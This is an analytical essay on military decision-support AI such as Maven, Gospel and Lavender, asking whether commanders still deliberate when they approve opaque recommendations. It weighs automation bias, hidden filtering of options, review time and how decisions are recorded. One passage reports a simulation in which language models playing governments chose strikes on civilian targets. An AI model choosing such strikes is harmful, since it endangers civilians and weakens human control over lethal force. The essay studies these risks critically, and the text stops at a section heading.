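# Whether human deliberation can be reconstructed when military decisions rely on opaque AI

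## What counts as deliberation, and what would it mean to reconstruct it?

Armed forces use software to help people choose targets, decide where to send units and predict what an enemy is likely to do next. Such software, usually called a decision-support system, gives a human decision-maker analyses, predictions or recommendations but does not carry out the decision. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and engage a target with no person acting in between. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s. The early ones followed decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. Many newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data, and nobody writes down the resulting rules.

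A commander may now receive a recommendation from software without being able to find out how the software produced it. If the commander accepts it, it is unclear whether he or she has deliberated or only agreed. Later, perhaps after a strike has killed the wrong people, others will want to know what the commander weighed and why the attack went ahead. Whether they can find out depends on how much the commander deliberated and what records were kept.

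### Deliberation and its neighbours

Deliberation means weighing reasons for and against the available options, with a real possibility of changing one's mind. A reason is a consideration that counts for or against an option, such as that the building stores rockets or that families sleep next door. A confidence score of 85% is at most evidence that such a reason exists. The options usually include waiting, watching for longer, using a smaller weapon and leaving the target alone. An officer who would have approved the strike whatever the file contained has followed a procedure without deliberating, even if the strike was right.

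Approving is therefore different from deliberating, though the two often go together. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, raised this point in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an ICRC study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. A complex system can combine several analyses, each of which once involved a person, into one output. The human can then only accept or reject a finished plan, so the decision becomes whether to trust the system.

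Monitoring, by contrast, means watching a process and stepping in when something goes wrong. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that a monitor may understand the system too poorly, or react too slowly, to step in usefully. Better monitoring also would not fix cases where a targeting system works exactly as designed and correctly identifies enemy combatants whom soldiers may lawfully attack, but misses the circumstances that make attacking them a bad idea.

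Trained intuition is the hardest of these to classify. Wood and Rebera draw on Aristotle's account of the virtuous person, who sees what a situation calls for and does it, mostly without consulting rules or working through an argument. They think soldiers with this kind of practical judgement, and enough knowledge of what a system does, can use opaque systems responsibly. If they are right, a good decision does not always need deliberation in the sense defined above. But intuition responds to the details of a situation, and a label with a score beside it shows very few of them. Intuition also leaves little record. An officer who refused a strike because "something looked off" may have been right, but investigators would still struggle to establish what the officer had noticed.

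### One target, step by step

American doctrine gives the fullest public description of how a target moves from suspicion to strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) issued it before most current AI tools arrived. It describes how the process should run, and practice under pressure may well fall short. Suppose an analyst suspects that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds missiles.

Staff begin by opening an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages for the intelligence, planning and legal information on the warehouse. Analysts ask what the building contributes to the enemy's missile force, how soon the enemy would feel its loss and how fast they could repair or replace it.

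A target nomination is a proposal by a person or a system to attack a person, place or object. American doctrine uses the word "nomination" at two stages. Someone first nominates a target, such as a warehouse, for study. Much later, after the target has passed its checks, a command nominates it for attack within a set period.

Verification comes between those points and has two parts. The first is vetting, in which the intelligence agencies assess whether the building matches its description in the folder. Vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity or of both civilian and military use, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. The agencies' assessment does not bind the commander. The second part is validation, usually before a board, which checks whether the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with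 the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also maintain a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places.

Next, trained staff estimate the civilian harm by matching weapons to the building and using a standard, repeatable method to predict casualties. According to the Joint Chiefs, the decision to strike will not rest "solely" on "a mechanistic or numeric process", and cases above a set threshold go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. A military lawyer advises on whether the attack would be lawful. Finally, the joint force commander approves a prioritised list of targets. Before engaging any of them, the commander should also consider what intelligence the strike would lose, such as calls intercepted from the warehouse.

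People weigh reasons at nearly every one of these steps, and they are supposed to pass those reasons on with the target. The Joint Chiefs describe a process that "traces the analytical reasoning" behind each nomination, and note that units plan missions better when they can see that reasoning. So the idea of recovering why someone chose a target is older than AI. The doctrine allows less documentation when forces attack targets that appear at short notice.

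### Where software now enters

The best-documented system in this process is Maven Smart System, an American platform built mainly by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) classifies it as decision support and describes a workflow that goes from intelligence analysts to the people who choose targets, then to the firing units, and back to the analysts who assess the damage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the most detail on what users see.

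In the warehouse case, Maven would be involved from the start. Computer-vision models search live satellite and drone imagery and put a yellow box around anything that resembles a target, and analysts confirm or reject the label. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, to nominate targets, commanders can now have the system list them by type, such as missile batteries or radar stations, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Once a target is chosen, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out the attack. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike from the same screen.

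Militaries relied on computer models to estimate civilian harm well before machine learning. In public accounts, legal advice seems to be the step that software has affected least, because the legal tool CSIS describes helps staff with the rules on sharing intelligence with allies rather than with whether a strike is lawful.

There is a good case that all this helps people think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software does the collecting, analysts have more time for judgement, though they may not use it that way. Probasco reports that an Army corps with Maven matched the performance of the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people, compared with more than two thousand in the older cell. Army leaders also want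 to reach a thousand decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, with no two people reviewing the same case, each would have 72 seconds per decision. These figures measure throughput, and although CSIS concludes that Maven speeds up targeting without sacrificing analytical rigour, nearly all the evidence it offers is about speed.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Pentagon officials who put the number of users above 100,000 and credit Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

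Planning a whole operation follows a similar pattern. A staff works out several courses of action, or alternative ways to reach the commander's objective, tests each against what the enemy might do, and compares them. The commander picks one or sends the staff back to try again. Wood and colleagues describe systems that generate, evaluate and rank such options, and a former Maven technology chief has said that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about what people will do, for which accurate models do not exist. A single score in a ranked list may combine both kinds, such as how long a missile takes to arrive and whether the enemy will retreat. A commander who weighs three options on a screen has deliberated about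 those three, but perhaps nobody has considered any others.

Much about Maven remains unpublished. CSIS relied partly on internal Palantir documents that outsiders cannot read, and Probasco left out operational details because the system is in use. CSIS gives no error rates for the detections or the rankings. Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language-model functions until the company had a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. CSIS could not establish which model would replace it.

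### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's two best-known systems are harder to describe, because nearly everything public comes from unnamed officers or from the Israeli military. According to a neutral summary of the reporting in IEMed (2025), the yearbook of the European Institute of the Mediterranean, both help to build target profiles. Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) does this for fixed targets such as buildings, and Lavender does it for people. An investigation by two Israeli outlets, cited in The Conversation, found that Gospel produces targets "almost automatically".

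The same outlets reported on Lavender in April 2024. According to +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers did not have to check thoroughly why the system had picked a person or look at the underlying intelligence. In the Longreads (2024) extract, one source described spending about 20 seconds on each target.

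The Israeli military rejects this account. Its statement, IDF (2024), presents the tools as support for intelligence analysis. A spokesperson quoted by GPS Daily called Lavender a database that aids analysts and does not replace them, and said an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the spokesperson was describing what directives require, while the officers were describing what they did. Officers can give both required approvals as a formality.

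Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools, including Gospel and Lavender, use faulty data and inexact approximations. Lavender's reported misidentification rate is about 10%. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, found no indication that anyone corrected the model while it was operating. Outsiders do not know exactly what data Gospel and Lavender take in, how they weigh it, or what their users saw on their screens.

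### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque to the extent that the people relying on it cannot find out how it got from its inputs to its output. Wood and Rebera build on a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, which traced opacity to three sources: companies and states keep the workings secret, users lack the technical training to follow them, and learned models are so large, and arrange information so differently from human reasoning, that an expert with full access can still fail to follow them.

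Wood and Rebera also distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when a person could understand it but its actual users cannot, because they lack training or time, or because developers retrain it every few weeks and each version is obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it. It is opaque in principle when no human, including its developers, is in a position to understand it. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. This may be a little too strong, since one of their grounds for opacity in principle is that nobody has yet worked out the relevant mathematics, and someone may still do so. An engineer with a saved copy of a model can run the same image through it again and record every multiplication, but even this complete record might not tell a commander what about the warehouse produced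 the label "missile store".

Ordinary software can be opaque, and an AI's conclusion can sometimes be checked, so calling Lavender a database does not by itself show that its users could check its output. If a row in a plain table reads "warehouse, military, confirmed" and the user cannot see who entered the word "confirmed", when, or on what evidence, the table is opaque, however simple its program. Klare's account of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, points to a failure of this ordinary kind, an intelligence map that nobody had updated. By contrast, a neural network might label a vehicle in a single photograph and display the photograph beside the label. The network's path from pixels to label is hidden, but an analyst can look at the photograph and see a school bus. The analyst can therefore check the label without understanding the model, but this is not possible when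 the input is thousands of phone records that no one could read.

Opacity also depends on who is examining the system. A judge with a security clearance can get past secrecy, and an investigator with six months and a team of engineers can overcome their own lack of training, but a commander with four minutes can do neither.

### Two senses of reconstruction

"Reconstruction" can mean establishing from evidence, after the event, what a decision-maker knew, weighed and took as a reason. It can also mean restoring deliberation by changing a system or procedure so that its users weigh reasons again instead of merely approving outputs.

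Restoring deliberation helps the commander at the time of the decision and the people within range of the weapon. The ICRC's recommendations support this by calling for users to be able to understand and challenge a system's output, check it against another source, and have enough time to think. Even a perfect record does not help a commander who lacks these things when making the decision.

People want different things from a reconstruction. Military investigators mainly want to know what failed so that they can prevent it from happening again. A criminal court has to establish what a particular person knew and intended. Legislatures care more about whether the approval procedure works across thousands of strikes than about any single strike. Victims and their families may want to know why a particular house was struck and whether anyone considered who was inside.

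All of them depend on the decision record, the stored evidence of a decision: the data, the system version, the advice shown, the human actions and any stated reasons. A good record does not guarantee that there was deliberation to recover. A log can preserve every input, every score and the exact second of the click even if nobody weighed the decision. A commander can also think hard about a strike without leaving any trace of it.

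## Why might an opaque recommendation limit a commander's judgement?

Critics of military AI argue, for at least five reasons, that an opaque recommendation leaves a commander too little to deliberate about. They fear losing what Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, calls "meaningful human deliberation". Drinkall means that an operator can critically assess and compare the courses of action a system generates, has enough time to do so, and knows enough about the system's limits to reflect on its output instead of passively accepting it. Drinkall treats this as a precondition for meaningful human control, the standard that many states and campaigners apply to autonomous weapons.

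### Evidence without grounds

To weigh a piece of evidence, a commander needs to know how much it adds to what he or she already knows, which depends on what the evidence is based on. An opaque recommendation does not show its basis, so the commander cannot properly weigh it against anything else.

A commander who cannot see what evidence a recommendation is based on may not know how much weight to give it. Suppose a commander thinks a warehouse is equally likely to be military or civilian. A human source then reports that it is military. Such reports are four times as likely when a building is military as when it is civilian, so the odds rise to four to one, a probability of 80%. A decision-support system also labels the building military, and its labels are as reliable as the source's reports. If the system used separate evidence, such as radar images, the commander should multiply the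 odds by four again, which gives sixteen to one, or 94%. But if the source's report was entered into a database and the system drew its label from that entry, the label adds nothing and the probability should stay at 80%.

The commander sees the same label whether the second source is independent or a copy of the first. The chance that the building is civilian is one in five if the source is a copy (80% confidence in the label) and one in seventeen if it is independent (94%). A copy always agrees with its original, while an independent source sometimes does not, so the agreement should make the commander slightly more suspicious of copying, but it cannot show whether copying occurred.

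A similar problem arises when the system disagrees with the human report. Suppose the system puts the odds at four to one that the building is civilian. If it never received the report, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the probability that the building is military returns to 50%. If its figure already takes the report into account, that probability is only 20%.

Intelligence officers have long known the copying problem as circular reporting, and they usually address it by tracing each claim back to its origin. In simple cases, a list of sources beside the label would let a commander do the same without knowing how the model works. This works less well when a system merges as many feeds as Maven does. The list would show the commander that the human report was among the inputs, but not whether it accounted for nearly all of the score or almost none of it. The correct probability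 could then lie anywhere between 80% and 94%.

### Options the commander never sees

A commander can choose only among the options he or she knows about. Software that filters and ranks targets determines those options, usually before anyone with authority looks at them. If the commander cannot find out what the software dropped, part of the decision is made without the commander's judgement.

Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, makes this argument most fully in *The Triage Trap*. Talbert distinguishes the trap from automation bias, which is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. In 2003, for example, crews of the Patriot air-defence system trusted its automated threat classifications over contrary human observations, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. Those crews had the contrary evidence, whereas a commander in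 the triage trap sees one "best" target and never learns that there were others. Training commanders to be more sceptical does little good, because they have nothing to compare the target with.

Talbert describes a training exercise in which the side playing the enemy used an AI system to monitor a hotel's security cameras. A role-player from the other side left through a side exit, wearing a simple disguise and keeping their head down. The system moved that camera's feed down its list, below feeds with stronger matches. Nothing had malfunctioned. An analyst found the role-player only after another sensor suggested that the target had left the building. The analyst then rewound the footage by hand and noticed an uneven walk. This correction was possible because the footage was still available and the other sensor had given the analyst a reason to review it.

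The choice of software can also change the list of options. Drinkall had three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, play governments in 90 simulated crises. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. These off-the-shelf models, which newer ones have since overtaken, acted on their own rather than advising anyone. Still, a planning staff that asked both LLaMA and Gemini for options would probably have received noticeably different lists, and neither list would have shown what the other contained.

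A commander could meet Drinkall's standard of meaningful human deliberation and still be in the triage trap, because the standard covers only the comparison of options the system generated.

Human staffs also discard most possibilities before a briefing, and commanders value them for it. Software may even widen the choice, because it can search far more imagery than analysts can and find targets they would have missed. But a commander can ask a staff officer what the staff rejected, and a junior officer who disagreed may speak up. Software could offer something similar if its designers kept the rejected options and made them easy to open. Talbert wants doctrine to go further and require systems to show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty, even when this takes longer. Someone would still have to decide how many alternatives to show, and showing two hundred could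 hide the important one as effectively as showing only one. Talbert's other proposals, such as requiring a one-sentence reason before a strike, slow the approval of a target after the software has filtered the options.

### Acting on someone else's conclusion

A third argument concerns moral agency, which officers exercise when they act for reasons they themselves accept. An opaque recommendation gives them no reasons to weigh, so an officer who follows it only because the system produced it is deferring to the system. The officer's own agency therefore plays little part in the killing that results.

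*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes people who follow a system without looking at accessible evidence against it from people who look at that evidence and follow the system anyway. An officer who approves a strike on a house without opening the drone footage is negligent, in the paper's view. Its main concern, however, is the kind of deference shown by an officer who opens the footage, sees washing lines and children's bicycles, concludes that the building is a family home, and still approves the strike because the system gave the building a high score.

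Jovchevski and colleagues give three accounts of how the second officer's autonomy is harmed. The officer may be acting on beliefs that he or she could easily recognise as inconsistent. Deferring may also weaken the officer's ability to revise beliefs. Finally, an institution that encourages too much trust in its machines can lead officers to stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide. They consider the last account the strongest, because the other two cover only some cases or depend on further conditions.

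Deferring to a recommendation can also protect a commander from blame. Drinkall borrows the term "agency laundering" for the practice of distancing oneself from morally suspect actions by blaming an algorithm. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think software for predicting reoffending was particularly reliable, but preferred to use it because it reduced their own professional risk. Officers may face a similar incentive, because one who wrongly overrules the software could face more questions than one who went along with it.

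However, deferring can itself be a considered decision. A patient who lets a surgeon choose the technique has not given up agency, and a commander who has studied a system's record may have good reasons to rely on it. Jovchevski and colleagues accept this where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at tasks that people cannot check in a reasonable time, if at all. This argument works well for questions of fact, such as what type of launcher a photograph shows. But a recommendation to attack usually combines several facts with a judgement that the attack is worth the harm it would cause. A commander can defer on the facts and keep the judgement only if the recommendation separates them, and a list of targets ranked by "importance" does not. Experiments on how often officers actually defer to software have produced conflicting results.

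### Judgements that resist scoring

Good decisions in war sometimes depend on features that nobody thought to list beforehand. A targeting system can miss these even when it works as designed, and if the system is opaque, the commander cannot tell what it has missed.

Wood and Rebera illustrate this with what philosophers call "naked soldier" cases. A soldier who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine is still a lawful target, but someone looking at him through a rifle sight may hesitate, and may be right to. The designers of a targeting system could not anticipate every such circumstance. The legal rule of proportionality raises a related difficulty. It prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but there is no common unit for comparing a dead family with a destroyed missile store.

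Wood and Rebera add that if this human sensitivity could be written down as rules, engineers could build it into the machines, and probably would have done so already. This is the weakest part of their argument, because machines can learn some patterns that people cannot state as rules. Nobody can write down adequate rules for recognising a face, yet machines have learned to do it from examples. Similarly, a modern model's description of a picture of a man washing in a river may well include the fact that he is washing.

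Armed forces already use numbers in these judgements. An American strike needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President if the expected civilian deaths exceed a set number. Drinkall cites research that put this number at 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The number determines who has to make the judgement, but that official still has to decide whether the deaths would be excessive.

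Whatever machines can learn, any single score that combines military gain with civilian harm must contain an exchange rate between the two. A developer may have chosen the rate, or it may have emerged in training without anyone choosing it. A commander who accepts an opaque score accepts that rate without knowing what it is. Showing the estimates of military gain and civilian harm separately would avoid this and leave the commander to compare them.

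### No time to weigh anything

Reviewers have a fixed amount of time to deliberate. If a system produces nominations faster than reviewers can examine them, they will end up approving or rejecting nominations without weighing them. A single reviewer who handles fifty nominations in an eight-hour shift has 9.6 minutes for each, even without a break.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) uses illustrative figures to compare an AI system that might generate 50 targets a day with a traditional process that produces 100 a year. Neither figure is an observed rate. One officer reviewing every target over 240 eight-hour shifts a year would have about 19 hours for each under the traditional process, but less than ten minutes if the AI system generated 50 per shift. In that time, the officer could watch a clip, read a summary and perhaps telephone someone, but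 probably could not read the intelligence file and also question the analyst and the lawyer.

A counterargument is that pace and opacity are different problems. A transparent system that produced fifty nominations a shift would still leave a reviewer 9.6 minutes for each. Ten reviewers sharing the work would have 96 minutes for each, and a commander can also cap the number of nominations. On this view, the armed force that sets the pace is at fault. Jovchevski and colleagues argue this about the reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's output. If the reviewers could not reasonably have had time to check, the wrongful deaths come from misuse of the system and not from the reviewers' automation bias. Opacity does make a shortage of time worse, since a reviewer with nine minutes can check a label against a photograph but can do very little with an unexplained score. For some tasks, such as shooting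 down incoming missiles, almost nobody wants a long deliberation.

Pace may affect how much force an army uses even when every strike is lawful. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that the law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require anyone to attack every lawful target. Armies leave many targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they lack the capacity to attack them all. Software that multiplies the available targets removes part of that capacity limit and moves armies closer to the most destruction the law allows. A commander can always leave a target alone, but probably gives that option less attention when fifty more nominations are waiting and the headquarters counts strikes.

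Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical. Nobody yet knows whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software or would just work their people harder. As remedies, he and Shany consider presuming that a strike assisted by such a system is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or permitting these strikes only against high-value targets. A fixed threshold can limit a commander's judgement without replacing it, so it is compatible with the claim that proportionality is hard to reduce to a score. Shereshevsky admits that such rules could backfire if they encouraged the defending side to place more of its forces among civilians.

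### Commanders have always relied on minds they could not inspect

The strongest objection to most of these arguments is that commanders have always acted on advice whose reasoning they could not examine. They have relied on informants whose names they never learned, conclusions from allied intelligence services that would not share the underlying evidence, and the hunches of experienced sergeants. It is unclear why opaque software should destroy commanders' judgement if these sources did not.

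Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair, a serving army officer, expect advanced AI to produce plans that look as wrong to commanders as General Grant's Vicksburg plan looked to General Sherman in the American Civil War (*Alien Oracles*, 2025). In 1863, Grant planned to take Vicksburg by marching his army deep into enemy territory without a secure supply line. Sherman, an able commander, thought the plan was reckless and expected it to fail. He did his part anyway because he knew and trusted Grant, and Vicksburg fell.

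Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that trust does not require transparency, because we trust colleagues without being able to see the mental processes behind their decisions. Wood draws on psychological research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use words about trust to refer to four qualities: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. According to Wood, an opaque system that had passed tests under a great many conditions, and that always held back when targets were unclear or civilians were near, could earn trust on all of these except perhaps sincerity. On this view, critics who demand that a machine be explainable before anyone may rely on it are applying a standard that no human adviser meets.

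Defenders of the stricter standard reply that a commander can question a human adviser and hold that person responsible. A commander who doubts an analyst can ask what the analyst saw, how sure they are, and what would change their assessment. Analysts know when they give advice that they could lose their careers or face trial if they lie or are careless. People also tend to make recognisable kinds of mistakes. An experienced commander learns to allow for an analyst who is tired, ambitious or too attached to a theory, but will find it harder to allow for an error that no person would make.

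The reply has limits. An anonymous informant may be out of reach, and people who explain their reasoning may be rationalising. A commander can also question a language model, although its answers may not describe what produced the advice. Still, the reply shows that the double-standard charge is only half right. Commanders do not demand to see inside anyone's brain, so it would be unfair to demand the equivalent from a machine. But they do expect an adviser to be able to say what a conclusion rests on, and an institution to be able to hold someone responsible for it. Applying those expectations to software is not a double standard, and many opaque systems fail to meet them.

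Vicksburg supports the objection less well than it first appears to, because Sherman was carrying out the orders of Grant, a superior officer who was responsible for the plan. A commander who receives a recommendation from software is in Grant's position, because he or she must make the decision. Hill and Blair acknowledge that this role can be reversed when they write of commanders who become the agents of an AI system's strategies. But if the commander is an agent and the system cannot bear responsibility, nobody is responsible for the plan as Grant was.

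### Handlers and practical judgement

Wood proposes that people who work with opaque systems should think of themselves as handlers, like those of military dogs, rather than users. A dog is trainable and often highly reliable, but its handler cannot see why it acts as it does, and it may disobey. Handlers cope by knowing their dogs well enough to notice when something seems wrong, just as pilots and tank commanders sense trouble in their machines before they can say what it is. Training also affects how a dog carries out a command. Told to fetch an object, a Labrador trained for hunting will run straight for it, while one trained to guide a blind person will take care not to endanger that person. Wood prefers this analogy to an older comparison with child soldiers, and to the "centaur" that fuses human and machine, because it draws attention to the machine's unpredictability and places responsibility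 on the person who deploys it.

The analogy makes responsibility clearer, but its account of trust is harder to apply to targeting software. A handler works with the same dog for years, whereas models are retrained frequently, so an officer's feel for one version could be misleading with the next. The dog's posture and movement also give the handler cues that a score on a screen does not. The most serious difference is that a handler usually learns within minutes whether a dog has found explosives, while an officer may never learn who was in the house. Without that feedback, familiarity can make an officer more confident but no more accurate. Wood notes that owners who know their pets well are not always better at predicting their behaviour, and accepts that handlers also need some technical knowledge.

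Wood and Rebera make a broader case for practical judgement. A commander who cannot judge a system's reasoning can still judge its performance, the situation, and whether the two suit each other. They treat judgement as a finite resource that fatigue and overload use up. They argue that the default should be to avoid opaque systems. A commander should hand a task to one only if doing everything without it would exhaust the judgement needed for other decisions, and only after considering more predictable software and help from other people.

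A commander watching an enemy mobilise may be able to handle the present threats but expect to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens a second front or begins sabotage behind her lines. She might then let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles on its own, so that she can keep her attention for decisions that need deliberation.

It is a good answer to the argument from pace, but it depends on commanders knowing how much judgement they have left, which exhausted people often misjudge. Wood and Rebera rely partly on superiors, who can withdraw the authority to use a system from subordinates unfit to exercise it. They also suggest that a commander who delegated correctly should finish the period with almost no judgement to spare, since any surplus means the commander delegated too much. This seems too strict, because commanders need to keep some judgement in reserve for an unexpected crisis.

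Their case is also stronger for some decisions than for others. A commander with experience, test results and time can judge sensibly whether a system should be in use at all, but general familiarity with the system is only a rough guide to whether to accept its nomination of one particular warehouse. Wood and Rebera would say that responsibility for a function never passes to the machine that takes it over. On that view the officer answers for the strike, but being responsible does not give the officer the information needed to decide on it well.

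### Can a good record replace understanding?

Hill and Blair go further than Wood and Rebera and argue that commanders should base their trust in a system on its proven performance rather than on explanations. They reason that commanders want correct advice and can measure how often a system is right without understanding it. They add that explanations may be reassuring but have little to do with how the system reached its output, and that nobody will have time to check them in battle.

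Hill and Blair also think that the best advice will often be the hardest to understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake but that later proved pivotal. A commander who insisted on understanding every recommendation would have rejected a move like that. Hill and Blair mention a 2024 simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed down to question an AI system's logic. They see this as a military problem, though someone who cares about deliberation might find it encouraging.

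Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself. In war the outcome is often disputed and the enemy adapts. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real forces. A system with an excellent record may do badly against an enemy that has studied it. Average accuracy is also little help in judging a single case. Even if a system is right 90% of the time, the commander needs to know whether this warehouse is among the other 10%, and the warehouses it gets wrong may have something in common.

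Hill and Blair propose comparing several independently developed systems. They take the idea from artillery, where crews fire only when two separate calculations of the firing data match. The recommendation goes to the commander if the systems agree. Otherwise, people investigate, since the disagreement may reveal bad data or a hidden bias. This would catch many errors specific to one model, but not errors in the data the systems share. Two fire-control teams with the same wrong map reference will agree, and three AI systems that all draw on one mistaken human report will agree that the warehouse is military. Agreement is strong evidence only if the systems have independent sources as well as independent developers. Artillery crews can also correct their aim after seeing where a shell lands, but the correction comes too late for people in a house that the first shell hits.

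There is little field evidence on how these systems perform. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the civilian harm monitor Airwars, is one of the few public attempts to find some. It compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before and 153 in the two years after, and the minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. The share of alleged strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

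The rise in strikes accounts for most of the rise in deaths. At the earlier rate of about 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so roughly 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. One in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is only about nine, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the higher share later. The rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The administration also loosened a rule that had required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, outsiders cannot compare strikes that used Maven with those that did not.

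Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, but the same counts do not show that Maven increased it. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept, which published the analysis jointly, that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Bot Mutiny also cites figures from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* that put the first models' accuracy at detecting objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions below 30%, and at times below 10%. Those figures describe software that is now many generations old, and they may not apply to Somalia because developers first trained the models on drone footage from there.

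One strike that Shabibi describes bears more directly on the argument from performance. In 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat later told the broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Both friends died and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven was right that there was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was in judging who was in it, and a record of accurate detections would not have helped the commander foresee that mistake.

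The argument from performance is weakest for decisions to go to war. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) points out that a war contains many decisions to use force but only one decision to begin it, usually against a new enemy, so there are few past cases to train or test a system on, and those few may not resemble the next. Bad advice is also nearly impossible to expose afterwards. If a government strikes first because a system interpreted troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody can observe what those troops would have done otherwise. Analysts could still test parts of such a system, such as how accurately it counts tanks in satellite images, but its inference from the tanks to the enemy's intentions would remain untested.

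## Do military personnel trust automated advice too much or too little?

Many critics of opaque recommendations expect officers to approve whatever the software proposes. Psychologists have good evidence that this tendency, known as automation bias, is common. But people also reject algorithmic advice that is at least as good as the alternative, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Calibrated reliance lies between the two and means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. The few experiments on military personnel have found less automation bias than the critics expected. However, those experiments took place on screens with no lives at stake, and reports from Gaza describe something closer to what the critics feared.

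### Why people stop checking

In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues asked students to monitor the instruments of a simulated aircraft. Some of the students had a computer aid that was usually right. These students tended to miss events that the instruments showed but the aid failed to flag, and to follow wrong prompts that the instruments contradicted. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call these omission errors and commission errors in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* An officer makes an omission error by overlooking a school that the software did not mark, and a commission error by approving a strike on a family home that the software mislabelled as a command post.

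The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort and usually turns up nothing. If a system is wrong once in a hundred cases, a reviewer has to check 99 sound nominations for every bad one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A long run of correct advice therefore makes the next wrong recommendation harder to catch.

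Mistakes can fall even as automation bias rises, if the system is accurate enough. Suppose a system errs in 10% of its nominations and alert reviewers catch 70% of the errors. Out of 1,000 nominations, 30 wrong ones get through. If a better system errs in 1% and its complacent reviewers catch 20% of the errors, eight get through. But if the better system also produces ten times as many nominations, 80 get through.

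Automated advice also diffuses responsibility. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people protect themselves from guilt by sharing the blame for a decision with a machine or the chain of command that authorised it. Adding a second reviewer can also diffuse responsibility. Suppose an officer working alone catches 80% of false nominations and misses one in five. Two officers who checked independently and just as carefully would miss one in 25. But if each relies on the other and catches only half, together they miss one in four, more than the officer working alone. Skitka's group later found that pairs of people made automation errors about as often as individuals did.

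### Why people reject good advice

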